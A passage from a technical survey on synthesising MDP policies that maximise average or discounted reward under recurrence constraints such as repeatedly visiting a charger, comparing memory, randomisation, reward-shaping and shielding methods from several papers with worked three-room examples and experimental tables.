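These results for MDPs require the target visits with probability 1, so a set of runs with total probability 0 may violate the requirement. *Minimizing Expected Cost Under Hard Boolean Constraints, with Applications to Quantitative Synthesis* (2016) proves that when every possible run must satisfy the requirement, an optimal strategy may not exist, and even getting within ε of the best value may need infinite memory.

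A change to the three rooms shows how this can happen. Suppose a move from H to C fails half the time, leaving the agent in H, and that H has an emergency dock, which counts as a charger but which the agent can never leave. On one possible run, every attempt to enter C fails. If GF c must hold on that run too, the agent must eventually give up and enter the dock, where it earns nothing more.

With finite memory, a deterministic policy can make only a limited number of failed attempts before giving up, so each trip ends in the dock with at least some fixed probability. With probability 1 the agent eventually ends up there, and its average reward is 0. With infinite memory, the agent can allow more attempts on each trip as the patrol grows. If it allows 7 + i attempts on trip i, the probability that it ever enters the dock is at most 1/2⁸ + 1/2⁹ + …, which is 1/128, so its expected average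 reward is more than 0.99. Allowing more attempts brings this closer to 1, but no policy reaches 1, because the agent must always keep some chance of entering the dock.

If GF c only has to hold with probability 1, the agent never needs the dock. It can keep trying to enter C, and it succeeds after two attempts on average.

### Randomising instead of counting

An agent can also come close to the optimum without memory if it randomises. *Strategy Synthesis for Multi-Dimensional Quantitative Objectives* (Chatterjee, Randour and Raskin, 2012) shows that in games with an average reward and a Büchi condition, randomised memoryless strategies can get as close as deterministic finite-memory ones. At each step, with a small probability γ, the agent follows a strategy that heads for the target. Otherwise it follows one that earns a good average reward. Any positive γ satisfies the Büchi condition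 with probability 1, and a smaller γ brings the average closer to the optimum.

In one example, the player takes a profitable loop eight times and then visits the target once, for an average reward of 3/5. Leaving the loop with probability 1/9 at each step gives the same average, because the player still takes the loop eight times on average between departures.

Without an opponent, the conversion can be exact. In each state, the randomised policy makes each move as often as the finite-memory policy does in its final loop. In each cycle, a patrol with k steps of work leaves W on one of those k steps and turns towards C on one of its two steps in H, so the matching memoryless policy leaves W with probability δ = 1/k and takes each exit of H with probability 1/2. Both policies always leave C at once.

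To check its average reward, let w be the long-run share of steps spent in W. The agent moves from W to H on a share δw of all steps, and it must return from H to W equally often. It leaves H for W and C equally often, so it also moves from H to C on a share δw of all steps. It therefore spends a share 2δw of steps in H and δw in C. The three shares add up to 1, so w = 1/(1 + 3δ). With δ = 0.01, the average reward is about 0.971, and the mean gap between charger visits is 1/(δw) = 103 steps. The patrol with k = 100 has the same average reward and mean gap.

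The individual gaps differ, however. Under the patrol, every gap lasts exactly 103 steps. Under the randomised policy, half of the gaps last two steps, because the agent goes from C to H and straight back to C. The others last 204 steps on average. About one gap in 300 is longer than 1,000 steps, and gaps have no maximum length. A run in which the agent never leaves W is even possible, although its probability is 0.

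Randomness can't always replace memory when a game has several averages to satisfy at once. Chatterjee and colleagues describe a game in which the player has to balance two averages by always choosing the opposite of the opponent's last choice, which the player must therefore remember. If the player uses a randomised memoryless strategy instead, the opponent can keep the averages permanently unbalanced.

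### The perturbation method

Chen, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes for Efficiency with Surveillance Tasks*, turn the idea of mixing into an algorithm that comes with a bound on the loss. Their objective is efficiency, meaning the long-run ratio of reward to cost. If every action costs 1, this is the average reward. They note that the exact optimum needs infinite memory and makes visits less and less frequent, so they look for an ε-optimal policy that is memoryless. When every state can reach every other, the method has three steps:

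1. Compute a policy that maximises efficiency and ignores the required visits. A linear program can do this.
2. Choose a surveillance policy that visits every state infinitely often, such as picking every action with equal probability.
3. At each step, follow the surveillance policy with probability δ and the efficient policy otherwise.

To bound δ, Chen and colleagues calculate, for each state, how much reward the agent gains or loses if it follows the surveillance policy for one step and the efficient policy from then on. If every action costs 1 and D is the largest such change, the total loss is at most δD, so any δ up to ε/D keeps the loss within ε. For other costs, the calculation also includes the change in cost, and the limit on δ is multiplied by the smallest action cost.

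In the three rooms, the efficient policy stays in W and returns there from anywhere else. Suppose the surveillance policy chooses every move by a fair coin. In W, the coin sends the agent to H half the time, which loses one step of work, so the expected loss is 1/2. In H, it sends the agent to C instead of W half the time, which loses two steps, so the expected loss is 1. In C, it delays the agent by one step half the time, so the expected loss is 1/2. The largest expected loss is 1, so δ can be as large as ε.

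With δ = ε = 0.01, the mixed policy earns about 0.995, so it loses only half of what the bound allows. But its mean gap between charger visits is 39,801 steps, because a visit requires two unlikely moves in a row. In W, the agent moves to H with probability 0.005 per step. From H, it continues to C with probability 0.005 and otherwise returns to W. The policy with a fair coin in H avoids this problem because only leaving W is unlikely.

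The table compares policies that all earn an average of 0.99. For the mixed policy, δ is about 0.02, the largest value that keeps the actual loss within 0.01.

| Policy | Mean gap between visits | Longest possible gap |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol with k = 297 | 300 | 300 |
| Leave W with probability 1/297, fair coin in H | 300 | no limit |
| Efficient policy mixed with coin-flipping | about 10,100 | no limit |

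All three policies are ε-optimal for ε = 0.01, so the problem as stated gives no reason to prefer the patrol. A time limit on the gaps would exclude the two randomised policies. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they do not maximise the frequency of visits, and that an inefficient surveillance policy requires a small δ, which makes visits rarer. As a heuristic, they suggest modifying the efficient policy to get the surveillance policy, so that the two differ as little as possible in efficiency.

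If some states cannot reach each other, the method first chooses which end components the agent should settle in, much as the algorithm for whole MDPs above does. It then mixes in a surveillance policy only inside those components. If the efficient policy already visits a target infinitely often in those components, the method skips the mixing, and the result is exactly optimal.

In their case study, a robot on a 9 × 9 grid searches for items and delivers them to one of two corners, which it has to visit infinitely often while carrying an item. A delivery earns a reward of 2 in one corner and 1 in the other, and every move has a cost that depends on the distance to the corners. The efficient policy circulates through six squares near the more valuable corner and achieves an efficiency of 0.116. It keeps making deliveries because they are its only source of reward, so it satisfies the requirement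 without any mixing. The case study therefore doesn't test the perturbation step, which only matters when the required visits reduce the reward, as trips to a charger do.

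## Adding a discounted task reward: the visit is always postponed

With an average task reward, the three-room agent has an optimal policy, although it needs infinite memory. If the designer discounts the task reward instead, the agent may have no optimal policy, even with infinite memory.

With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that starts in W, works for n steps, then goes to the charger and stays there earns 1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − 0.9ⁿ)/0.1. This is about 6.51 for n = 10, 8.78 for n = 20 and 9.95 for n = 50. The policy satisfies GF c for every n. The least upper bound of these values is 10, but only an agent that works at every step earns 10, and that agent never charges.

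More complicated policies have the same problem. Suppose an admissible policy earns V. Working for one extra step and then following this policy earns 1 + 0.9V, which is 1 − 0.1V more than V and therefore a gain whenever V is below 10. The new policy is also admissible, because an extra step at the start never affects GF c. Postponing the first visit by one step therefore improves every admissible policy.

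A trip to the charger always takes three steps away from work, but discounting makes the lost reward smaller when the trip comes later. If the agent makes the trip after n steps of work, it loses 0.9ⁿ(1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = 2.71 × 0.9ⁿ in discounted reward. A 20-step battery allows at most n = 17, which gives a loss of 0.45. To stay within 0.01 of the bound, an agent that never randomises must work for at least 54 steps before its first trip.

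### One required visit is enough

The same argument applies to F c, which only requires the agent to charge once, since working for an extra step first is still always better. With an average reward, F c doesn't have this problem, because the agent can visit C once, return to W and stay there, for an average of 1.

*On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints* (Savas, Verginis and colleagues, 2021) proves that an optimal policy may not exist when an agent must reach a target at the lowest discounted cost. In its two-state example, the agent starts outside the target and can either wait for free or move there at a cost of 1, after which there are no more costs. If it moves with probability δ at each step, its expected cost is δ/(1 − β(1 − δ)), where β is the discount factor. For β = 0.9, this is about 0.092 with δ = 0.01 and 0.0099 with δ = 0.001. Any positive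 δ gets the agent to the target with probability 1, but a smaller δ always costs less, so no δ is optimal. Adding a cost for waiting may not help. If each step of waiting costs 0.1, waiting forever costs 0.1/(1 − β), which is less than the cost of moving at once when β is below 0.9.

*Optimizing Rewards while meeting ω-regular Constraints* (Zeitler, Miller and colleagues, 2024) studies the general problem of maximising a discounted reward among the policies that satisfy a formula with probability 1. Its counterexample has three states: a start, a reward state and a goal. From the start, action U leads to the reward state and action S leads to the goal. The reward state always leads back to the start, and the agent can never leave the goal. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each step in the reward state and must visit the goal infinitely often, which here means reaching it once.

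An agent that visits the rewarded state k times before it goes to the goal earns a discounted reward of γ(1 − γ²ᵏ)/(1 − γ²). With γ = 0.9, this is 0.90 for k = 1, 4.16 for k = 10 and 4.73 for k = 30. The least upper bound is γ/(1 − γ²), about 4.74, and only an agent that never reaches the goal earns it. A memoryless deterministic policy that satisfies the constraint must choose S immediately, so it earns 0.

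### Why safety constraints are different

If the constraint is a safety requirement such as G ¬d, and some policy satisfies it with probability 1, an optimal policy always exists and can be memoryless and deterministic. Zeitler and colleagues take this result from work by Miller and others on aircraft controllers.

An agent violates G ¬d at a definite step, so a planner can rule out violations in advance. The planner keeps only the states from which the agent can avoid d forever, and deletes every action that might lead out of them. Every remaining policy is admissible, which leaves an unconstrained discounted problem.

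No such deletion is possible for GF c, because staying in W violates the formula only if it continues forever. The policy that works for n steps before charging matches "always work" for those n steps, so its reward approaches 10 as n grows. Each of these policies is admissible, but their limit, "always work", is not. This cannot happen with a safety requirement, because a violation by the limit policy would occur at some finite step, and every policy that matches it through that step would violate the requirement too.

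### Following the reward first and the formula later

Near-optimal policies do exist. Zeitler and colleagues construct one in three steps:

1. Remove every state from which the agent cannot satisfy the formula with probability 1, and every action that might lead to such a state.
2. On what remains, compute one memoryless deterministic policy that maximises the reward and ignores the formula, and another that satisfies the formula with probability 1 from every state.
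3. Follow the first policy for k steps, then the second one forever.

Suppose that no reward is negative and the largest is R. Then the discounted rewards after the first k steps add up to at most γᵏR/(1 − γ), so the policy is ε-optimal if k is large enough to make this bound at most ε. (The printed proof mistakenly reverses this last inequality.) In the three rooms with γ = 0.9, k = 44 is enough for ε = 0.1, k = 66 for ε = 0.01 and k = 88 for ε = 0.001.

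The whole computation takes polynomial time and also detects when no policy satisfies the formula with probability 1. The product with a limit-deterministic automaton extends it to all ω-regular properties, including every property LTL can express.

In the three rooms, the second policy must be one of the two trivial ones, since no other memoryless deterministic policy satisfies GF c. The agent therefore works for about 66 steps and then never works again. This is ε-optimal for ε = 0.01, because the discounted reward it gives up is less than 0.01.

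Zeitler and colleagues also prove that a memoryless policy can be ε-optimal if it randomises. They convert the policy above with a standard formula. In each state, the new policy chooses an action with probability equal to the discounted expected number of times the old policy takes it there, divided by the discounted expected number of visits to the state. The conversion preserves the discounted reward exactly, but it is harder to prove that it also preserves satisfaction. If the new policy could get trapped away from the target, the old policy could too, because both use the same actions in the states that form the trap.

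The conversion can greatly change how long the agent works before it leaves W. The agent that works for 50 steps and then stays at the charger has a memoryless counterpart that earns the same 9.95. This counterpart leaves W with probability 0.00058 at each step, so it works for about 1,737 steps on average. Leaving has to be this rare because a run that leaves W early loses most of its reward.

### When an optimal policy does exist

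Savas and colleagues give an exact test for whether their problem has an optimal policy. They first delete the actions that lower the probability of reaching the target. An optimal policy then exists if and only if some lowest-cost policy also reaches the target with the maximum probability, which a solver can check in polynomial time. The test carries over to GF c because, by the construction above, the constraint doesn't lower the least upper bound once step 1 is complete.

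In the three rooms, the only policy that earns 10 stays in W, so the test fails. Suppose the designer adds a bonus b for each move from H to C, paid in the step the agent spends in H. With γ = 0.9, an agent that leaves W at once and alternates between H and C earns 1 + 0.9b/0.19, which reaches 10 when b = 1.9. There is still no optimal policy if b is below 1.9. If b is 1.9 or more, an optimal policy exists, but the agent following it works only in the first step.

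Another way to guarantee an optimum is to allow only finitely many policies. *Synthesis of Discounted-Reward Optimal Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo, 2020) considers only memoryless deterministic policies on the product of the MDP and the automaton. It finds the best one with a mixed-integer linear program whose yes-or-no variables choose the action in each state. This restriction never lowers the best satisfaction probability, but it can greatly reduce the reward. For GF c in the three rooms, the agent must leave W immediately, so the best policy in this class earns 1, compared with a least upper bound of 10.

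Finding the best memoryless deterministic policy can also be hard. Savas and colleagues show that deciding whether one meets a given cost limit is NP-complete, and their proof relies on postponement. An agent travels through a graph to a destination and incurs a cost only on the last move, so discounting makes the cost lower the later it arrives. A memoryless deterministic agent that returns to a place will repeat the same loop forever, so its best option is the longest route without repeats. Deciding whether some route visits every place exactly once is the Hamiltonian path problem, which is NP-complete.

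### Rarer visits and later visits

The table compares the two kinds of task reward for runs that start in W, and includes the growing patrol from the previous section.

| Policy | Discounted reward (γ = 0.9) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol with k = 3 | 5.78 | 0.5 |
| Patrol with k = 17 | 9.49 | 0.85 |
| Patrol with k = 50 | 9.99 | 0.94 |
| Growing patrol | 4.74 | 1 |
| Work for 50 steps, then stay in C | 9.95 | 0 |
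| Work for 50 steps, then start the growing patrol | 9.97 | 1 |
| Stay in W (violates GF c) | 10 | 1 |

Early visits don't affect the average reward, so the growing patrol maximizes it even though it makes its first trip after a single step of work. The discounted reward depends mostly on when the first visits happen. With γ = 0.9, an agent that stops working after 50 steps loses almost none of the available reward, while the growing patrol loses more than half of it because it charges so often at the start.

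An average reward leads the agent to make its visits ever rarer, whereas a discounted reward leads it to postpone them until they barely affect the return. How long that takes depends on γ. With γ = 0.99, the upper bound on the return is now 100, and the agent has to work for at least 917 steps before parking at the charger to come within 0.01 of it.

The difference affects the choice of remedy. Under an average reward, a designer who accepts a loss of ε can get a regular patrol with a known period, but with discounting, an ε-optimal policy may do anything after the horizon as long as it keeps visiting the charger. The policy that works for 50 steps and then starts the growing patrol does well by both measures, but it would still drain a 20-step battery before reaching the charger.

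### Turning the constraint into a reward

The three-step construction requires the transition probabilities. For learners that don't know them, Zeitler and colleagues modify the MDP and its reward so that an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can look for a near-optimal policy.

They add a step counter to the state that runs up to a cutoff m. Starting at some step before m, each visit to a target state moves the run to a success level with a small probability ξ. If the run has not reached the success level by step m, the agent receives a large penalty. All other rewards stay the same. The random transition works like Hahn and colleagues' sink, except that the agent is penalized for missing it rather than rewarded for reaching it.

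The proof covers policies that use the counter for the first k steps and then act the same way whenever they are in the same state. A policy that violates the constraint has at least a fixed positive probability of getting trapped away from the target, where it can no longer reach the success level. If a policy satisfies the constraint, its probability of missing the success level approaches 0 as m grows. With a long enough test and a large enough penalty, policies that violate the constraint score below a fixed threshold, while those that satisfy it lose less than ε/2 to the penalty.

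The counter must be limited because an agent that could read it all the way to step m might visit the charger until the test ended and then work forever. If the agent stops using the counter at step k, its behaviour cannot depend on when the test ends.

### The experiments

Zeitler and colleagues test this approach on three aircraft tasks and a satellite task. In the aircraft tasks, the agent follows a leader by choosing between a safe controller and an experimental one, and it earns a reward of 1 for each step it uses the experimental controller. The first task requires one aircraft to reach a region near the leader without getting too close to the leader. The second adds two obstacles. In the third, two aircraft must each enter a shared region infinitely often, but entering together would break the separation rule.

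The training episodes last up to 400 steps, with γ = 0.995. If the agent violates the constraint, it receives a penalty of −r/((1 − γ)γᵀ), or about −1,485, where r is the largest reward per step and T is the maximum episode length. Discounted from step 400 back to the start, the penalty is worth −200, which cancels the most any policy could earn, even in an infinite run.

The experiments compare three learning algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC) learn from the shaped reward, while constrained policy optimization (CPO) receives the original reward and a separate cost for violations. A baseline uses PPO with penalties for safety violations only. Each table cell gives the reward as a percentage of the maximum, followed by the percentage of episodes that satisfied the whole constraint.

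| Method | One aircraft | One aircraft with obstacles | Two aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 78.4 / 2 | 94.3 / 20 | 99.2 / 0 |
| Shaped PPO | 53.1 / 100 | 89.2 / 100 | 59.4 / 100 |
| Shaped SAC | 48.7 / 100 | 92.8 / 100 | 100 / 0 |
| CPO | 40.5 / 100 | 24.3 / 0 | 22.6 / 12 |

Only shaped PPO succeeded on all three tasks. Zeitler and colleagues chose the policy with the highest success rate from each method's training, except for the baseline, where they chose the one with the highest reward. The table therefore shows each method at its best, which may be better than a typical run. CPO also trained for only about 2 million steps, compared with 8 million for the others.

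In the two-aircraft task, SAC learned never to send either aircraft towards the region, which is equivalent to staying in W because it earns the maximum reward and violates the constraint. The shaped reward doesn't favour this policy. Over 400 steps, a reward of 1 per step totals about 173 after discounting, and the penalty brings this down to about −27. A policy that earned 59.4% of the reward evenly over those steps, without a penalty, would score about 103. SAC therefore missed a better policy. Zeitler and colleagues suspect that it explored too little, because it settled on its policy very early in training. *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* (2024) describes this as a common problem in deep reinforcement learning, where policies often ignore an LTL constraint because the learner rarely sees it satisfied.

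The satellite task is to move to a new orbit with as little thrust as possible. The best learned policy used 57% more energy than the theoretical optimum when nothing was in the way, and 37% more when it had to avoid another satellite. Zeitler and colleagues attribute the smaller gap in the harder version to large variation between training runs.

### What a fixed-length episode can show

Only the two-aircraft task has a recurrence requirement, and a 400-step episode cannot show that visits continue forever. To approximate the requirement, Zeitler and colleagues record when each aircraft enters the region. Once both have entered, the episode moves to a success state with probability p. Otherwise, the record resets and both aircraft must enter again.

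A success is stronger evidence of many completed rounds when p is small. An agent that completes j rounds in an episode succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ʲ. With p = 0.1, ten rounds give a success rate of only 65%, and a rate near 100% would require several dozen. With p close to 1, a single round would usually be enough. The paper's list of training settings doesn't include p, so it is hard to know how many rounds the aircraft completed to reach 100%. The result is still good evidence that the two aircraft learned to share the region safely and return to it within an episode.

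It is weaker evidence about what happens after step 400, because the aircraft policies receive the elapsed time as an input throughout the episode. They therefore don't meet the theorem's condition that the policy stops using the counter. Such a policy could return to the region regularly for 400 steps and then stop.

The test can also fail a policy that satisfies the formula. An agent that first enters the region at step 500 and then keeps returning forever meets the recurrence requirement but fails every episode. A fixed-length episode effectively adds a deadline. This removes the incentive to postpone a visit forever, though the agent may still gain by delaying it until near the deadline.

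### Later approaches

One response is to discount the formula too, using discounted LTL. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) shows that if every operator uses the same discount factor, some finite-memory policy is optimal. With several discount factors, optimal policies may need infinite memory. These results treat the discounted formula as the only objective, and for GF c, staying at the charger can score better under that objective.

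*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) instead leaves the learned policy unchanged and adjusts its choices while it runs. The method enforces the strategy templates described earlier, such as the rule against staying in W forever. A "shield" counts how many times in a row the agent has passed up a required move and raises the probability of that move each time. An enforcement parameter sets how quickly the probability rises. The count resets to zero once the agent makes the move.

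If the agent can satisfy the formula from every state, a low enough enforcement setting keeps the discounted reward within any chosen ε of the unshielded policy's. Anand and colleagues prove the same for average reward under Büchi conditions when every state can also reach every other. In their average-reward tests on 383 random grids, stronger enforcement produced more visits and less reward, and the reward fell faster when the target was far from the rewarding area. They also applied the method to a simulated lunar lander, where the policy had been trained only to touch down safely and the shield had to steer it to the landing pad.

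Anand and colleagues left out discounted rewards because they make the problem too easy. An operator can keep enforcement very low at the start, while the rewards still count, and raise it later. This is a gradual version of following the reward first and the formula later, and it postpones the visits for the same reason. Anand and colleagues also suggest raising the enforcement parameter when a robot's energy is critically low. That would bring the visit forward when the robot needs it, but the signal has to come from the battery because GF c contains no information about energy.

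## Learning a task under a recurrence requirement

Anand and colleagues' shield corrects a policy after training. A learner can instead account for the charger during training, and the obvious way to do this is to reward the agent for charging.

### A bonus for time at the charger

Suppose the agent earns 1 for each step in W, as before, plus a bonus λ for each step in C, and the designer drops GF c as a separate constraint. If each cycle has k steps of work, m steps at the charger and two steps in the corridor, the average reward is

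(k + λm) / (k + m + 2).

Let M be the larger of 1 and λ. The numerator is at most M(k + m), so the average is below M for every k and m. The agent can earn an average of M by staying forever in W if λ is below 1, or in C if λ is above 1.

| Policy | Average for λ = 0.9 | Average for λ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in W | 1 | 1 |
| Stay in C | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| k = 3, m = 1 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| k = 100, m = 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
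| k = 100, m = 100 | 0.94 | 1.04 |

Raising λ from 0.9 to 1.1 takes the agent from never charging to never working, and no value in between makes a regular patrol optimal. Even at λ = 1, where both rooms pay the same, the agent has no reason to cross the unpaid corridor. (The growing patrol also averages 1 when λ is 1 or less, so it ties with staying in W, but nothing in the reward favours it.)

Under an average reward, no assignment of rewards to rooms and moves makes every optimal policy satisfy GF c ∧ GF w. Some memoryless deterministic policy is always optimal, and in the three rooms no such policy keeps visiting both C and W. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) proves that this kind of failure can occur and uses reward machines instead. A reward machine is a finite-state device that tracks part of the history, so the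 reward for a move can depend on what happened earlier.

One bit of history is enough to make the agent patrol, but not to control how often it charges. Suppose the machine gives a bonus μ for a charger visit only if the agent has worked since the last one. A patrol then averages (k + μ)/(k + 3), which equals 1 + (μ − 3)/(k + 3). If μ is below 3, a larger k is always better, so visits become rarer without limit. If μ is above 3, the best patrol has k = 1. If μ is exactly 3, the bonus offsets the three steps away from work, and every k gives the same average. No value of μ makes k = 17, the longest patrol that a 20-step battery allows, better than every other k.

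### A weighted sum with a limit on the bonus

*LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* also adds the two objectives, but it limits how much the agent can gain from visits. It maximises R + λV, where R is the discounted task reward and V is the value under eventual discounting. Every policy that satisfies the formula with probability 1 maximises V, so once the agent has such a policy, increasing λ gives it no incentive to visit more often.

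The paper proves that a large enough λ puts the formula first. Suppose every policy that misses the maximum of V misses it by more than some ε. If λ is above (R_max − R_min)/(ε(1 − γ)), where R_max and R_min are the largest and smallest rewards per step, then any policy that maximises the sum also maximises V. In the three rooms, with both discount factors at 0.9, every memoryless policy has a V of either 0 or 9, so any λ above 10/9 is enough. (The maximum is 9 rather than 10 because this version also discounts the first visit.)

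However, the theorem is about optimal policies, and this example has none. An agent that leaves W with probability δ at each step and then parks at the charger scores 1/(0.1 + 0.9δ) + 9λ. This score increases as δ shrinks, but drops by 9λ when δ reaches 0. The incentive to postpone charging therefore remains, and changing λ doesn't affect it, because the 9λ term is the same for every positive δ.

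The paper's main concern is the practical problem mentioned earlier, that learners often ignore a formula they rarely see satisfied. Cycle experience replay, or CyclER, therefore pays for partial progress:

1. Before training, it searches the automaton for every path from the start to an accepting state and every cycle from one accepting visit to the next, leaving out needless detours.
2. After each episode, it divides the run at the accepting visits. For each part, it calculates how much of each path or cycle the agent completed, with a reward of 1/n for each transition on a route of n transitions.
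3. It keeps the rewards from the route with the highest total and assigns them to the steps where the agent earned them.

For example, suppose the agent has to keep visiting red, green and yellow zones forever, and an episode reaches red and then green. The route "red, green, yellow" gives 1/3 for each zone reached, or 2/3 in total. Another route in the automaton, "red, then green and yellow at once", gives only 1/2, so CyclER uses the first. CyclER rewards each transition only once between accepting visits. Otherwise, the agent could collect rewards forever by repeating part of a route without finishing it.

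CyclER adds nothing for GF c by itself, because the automaton's only cycle is a single visit to the charger. The paper acknowledges that the method offers little for formulas with few conditions, unless the designer supplies a numerical measure of how close each condition is to being true. With such a measure, CyclER can reward the agent for getting closer to the charger.

The experiments use three simulated environments with continuous movement:

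- **FlatWorld:** a point on a plane has to keep visiting red, yellow and green zones and avoid a blue one. Small purple areas give a task reward.
- **ZonesEnv:** a robot with distance sensors has to keep visiting four coloured zones. Hazard areas give a small negative reward.
- **ButtonsEnv:** a robot has to keep pressing two buttons without touching moving obstacles. Bonus areas give a task reward.

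The main baseline, LCER, is Voloshin, Verma and Yue's eventual-discounting method without reward shaping. Two other baselines, TLTL and BHNR, use a numerical score for how close a run comes to satisfying the formula. Each table cell gives the average number of accepting visits per episode, followed by the average task reward.

| Method | FlatWorld | ZonesEnv | ButtonsEnv |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyclER | 2.0 / 45.3 | 1.8 / −27.8 | 2.6 / 30.4 |
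| LCER | 0 / 103.4 | 0 / −3.8 | 0 / 118.8 |
| LCER without the task reward | 0.8 / 30.8 | 0 / −2.7 | 0.6 / 13.2 |
| TLTL | not tested | 0 / −4.0 | 0 / 9.6 |
| BHNR | not tested | 0 / −0.8 | 0 / 35.8 |

CyclER was the only method to complete rounds in all three environments. In FlatWorld and ButtonsEnv, LCER earned the highest task reward by ignoring the formula, much as an agent in the three rooms would by staying in W. These are good results for learning to complete a round, but completing about two rounds per episode is weak evidence that the agent would continue indefinitely.

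In FlatWorld, CyclER agents averaged no visits at λ = 100, 2.0 at λ = 300 and 2.1 at λ = 400. Once λ was high enough for the agent to learn the rounds, raising it further within this range hardly changed how often the agent completed them. An agent trained without the task reward completed about as many rounds (2.2) but collected only 27.4 in task reward, so including the reward mainly changed the route.

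The user therefore can't use λ to choose a visit rate. The paper leaves λ to be tuned by trial and error. The number of visits also depends on the length of the training episodes, since a visit postponed past the end of an episode earns no reward.

### Planning for the lowest cost among satisfying policies

Other methods maximise the satisfaction probability first and use the task reward only to choose among the policies that achieve the maximum, so they don't weigh the formula against the reward. This objective is called lexicographic because it ranks policies the way a dictionary orders words, using the second letter only when the first letters match.

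LTL-constrained planning, which Voloshin and colleagues published in 2022, is an early example that learns the transition probabilities from a simulator. After sampling every action in every state, it works in three stages:

1. Find the maximal end components that contain an accepting state.
2. In each one, compute the policy with the lowest average cost, then make it choose a uniformly random action with a small probability η.
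3. Compute the cheapest route to these components, among the routes with the best chance of arriving.

The random actions in stage 2 ensure the agent keeps reaching the accepting state. In the paper's illustration, the loop with the lowest cost, 4 per step, never visits that state, while choosing uniformly among all actions costs about 5 per step. A policy that nearly always follows the loop satisfies the formula at a cost close to 4.

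In the three rooms, this produces the same mixture as Chen and colleagues' perturbation method, with the same very long gaps between visits. The mean gap is roughly 4/η², so halving η quadruples it. Each extra room in the corridor would multiply the gap by roughly 2/η. A user therefore can't predict the visit rate from η without knowing the layout. Voloshin and colleagues note that η can be arbitrarily small, which brings the cost closer to the optimum and makes the visits rarer. The weight λ in their objective balances the cost of reaching a component against the average cost inside it, so it doesn't directly affect the visit rate.

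The method also requires a known lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities. Without one, no amount of data could rule out a tiny chance that staying in C permanently breaks the agent. With the bound, the planner can calculate how many samples it needs to find the end components. In the Pacman experiment, the theoretical requirement was about 350 samples of each action in each state for this step alone, but the planner found a good policy after 11. Neither Pacman nor the other main experiment, in which a car has to reach a flag on a hill, has a recurrence requirement, so they don't test how often the agent returns.

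### A discounted reward in second place

*Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) presents a model-free version for discounted rewards. An ω-regular reward machine is a Büchi automaton with a reward on each transition. The agent first maximises the probability of visiting accepting states infinitely often, then the discounted sum of rewards.

The main example is a robot that patrols the four corner rooms of an office, A, B, C and D. A dangling wire blocks the way between A and B. The robot can avoid the wire by travelling from A to B through D and C and then retracing its steps, or it can try to fix the wire, which permanently disables the robot with probability 1/5. If the only reward is for completing a round, the robot may try the repair despite the risk.

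To see why, suppose every leg between neighbouring rooms takes equally long and the repair takes no time. A safe round has six legs, and a round past the repaired wire has four. With a discount factor close to 1, the values of the two strategies are roughly proportional to 1/6 and 0.8/4, so the risky one is worth about 20% more. If completing a round is also an accepting event, satisfying the requirement takes priority over reward, so the robot takes the safe route.

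The machine still leaves an incentive to postpone visits to c. With GF c as the requirement and work as the discounted reward, no optimal policy exists, for the reasons given in the previous section. Hahn and colleagues compute ε-optimal strategies, but ε limits only the loss of discounted reward, so a user can't infer from it how often a strategy visits c.

The same problem affects one of their proposed applications, a boat-racing game in which a learning agent collected points from targets instead of finishing the race. They suggest requiring the agent to finish eventually and using the points as the discounted reward. If circling the targets earns more than finishing, the agent would still gain by circling until discounting made further points worth almost nothing.

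In 2021, some of the same researchers studied lexicographic learning with several ω-regular objectives. The formulas alone do not determine k, as with Wagner and colleagues' two objectives.

### Learning without restarts

Kazemi and colleagues treat average reward as a secondary objective, and their agent learns in a single uninterrupted run. Most learning methods described so far train in episodes and return the agent to a starting state after each one, which may be impossible for a robot already in service.

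This approach allows only absolute liveness properties, so that no early mistake decides the outcome of a run. A property is an absolute liveness property if at least one run satisfies it and adding any finite beginning to a satisfying run produces another satisfying run. A satisfiable LTL formula φ expresses such a property exactly when φ is equivalent to Fφ. F c, GF c and FG c qualify, but G ¬d doesn't, because the added beginning could pass through d. A designer could use FG ¬d instead, but it only requires the agent to eventually stop entering d.

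The response formula G(w → F c) doesn't qualify either. A run in which neither w nor c ever occurs satisfies it, but adding one step of w at the start violates it, because c never follows. In the three rooms, a designer can use the equivalent formula GF c instead.

Kazemi and colleagues also assume that the environment is communicating, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other. The best satisfaction probability is then either 0 or 1, because if the agent can satisfy the formula anywhere, it can get there from any state.

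The learning algorithm, differential Q-learning, estimates both the best average reward and the relative value of each action. After each step, it calculates an error equal to the reward minus the estimated average reward, plus the best estimated value in the next state, minus the estimated value of the action just taken. It adjusts both estimates in proportion to this error.

The algorithm is only guaranteed to work if the product of the environment and the automaton is communicating too, which isn't always the case. For FG a ∨ FG ¬a, for instance, the automaton has to commit to one half of the formula and can never switch to the other. Kazemi and colleagues therefore add a reset action that returns the automaton to its initial state without moving the agent.

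Each accepting transition earns a reward of 1 and each reset carries a penalty. If the penalty is large enough, every memoryless policy with the best average reward on the product satisfies the formula with the highest possible probability. This can fail for policies with memory. For FG a, an agent can repeatedly leave a, reset, and return for a longer stay each time. Its average reward is the same as that of an agent that stays in a, but it violates the formula.

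For GF c, this translation gives a reward of 1 for each step in C, so with no task reward, the learner would again do best by staying at the charger.

### Calling the agent to the charger at random

To include a task reward, Kazemi and colleagues add one bit to the product:

- While the bit is 0, the agent earns the task reward, and at each step the bit changes to 1 with probability β.
- While the bit is 1, the machine adds a negative constant c₁ to every reward. This constant is large enough that even the best reward is then lower than the worst one with the bit at 0.
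- The bit returns to 0 when the agent takes an accepting transition. The agent can also reset the bit or the automaton, at a penalty c₂.

In effect, the machine starts penalising the agent at random moments and stops when the agent reaches the charger. In the three rooms, the task reward is 0 or 1, so c₁ has to be below −1. With c₁ = −2, a small β and a large penalty for resets, the best policy is to work until the bit changes, go to the charger, spend one step there and return.

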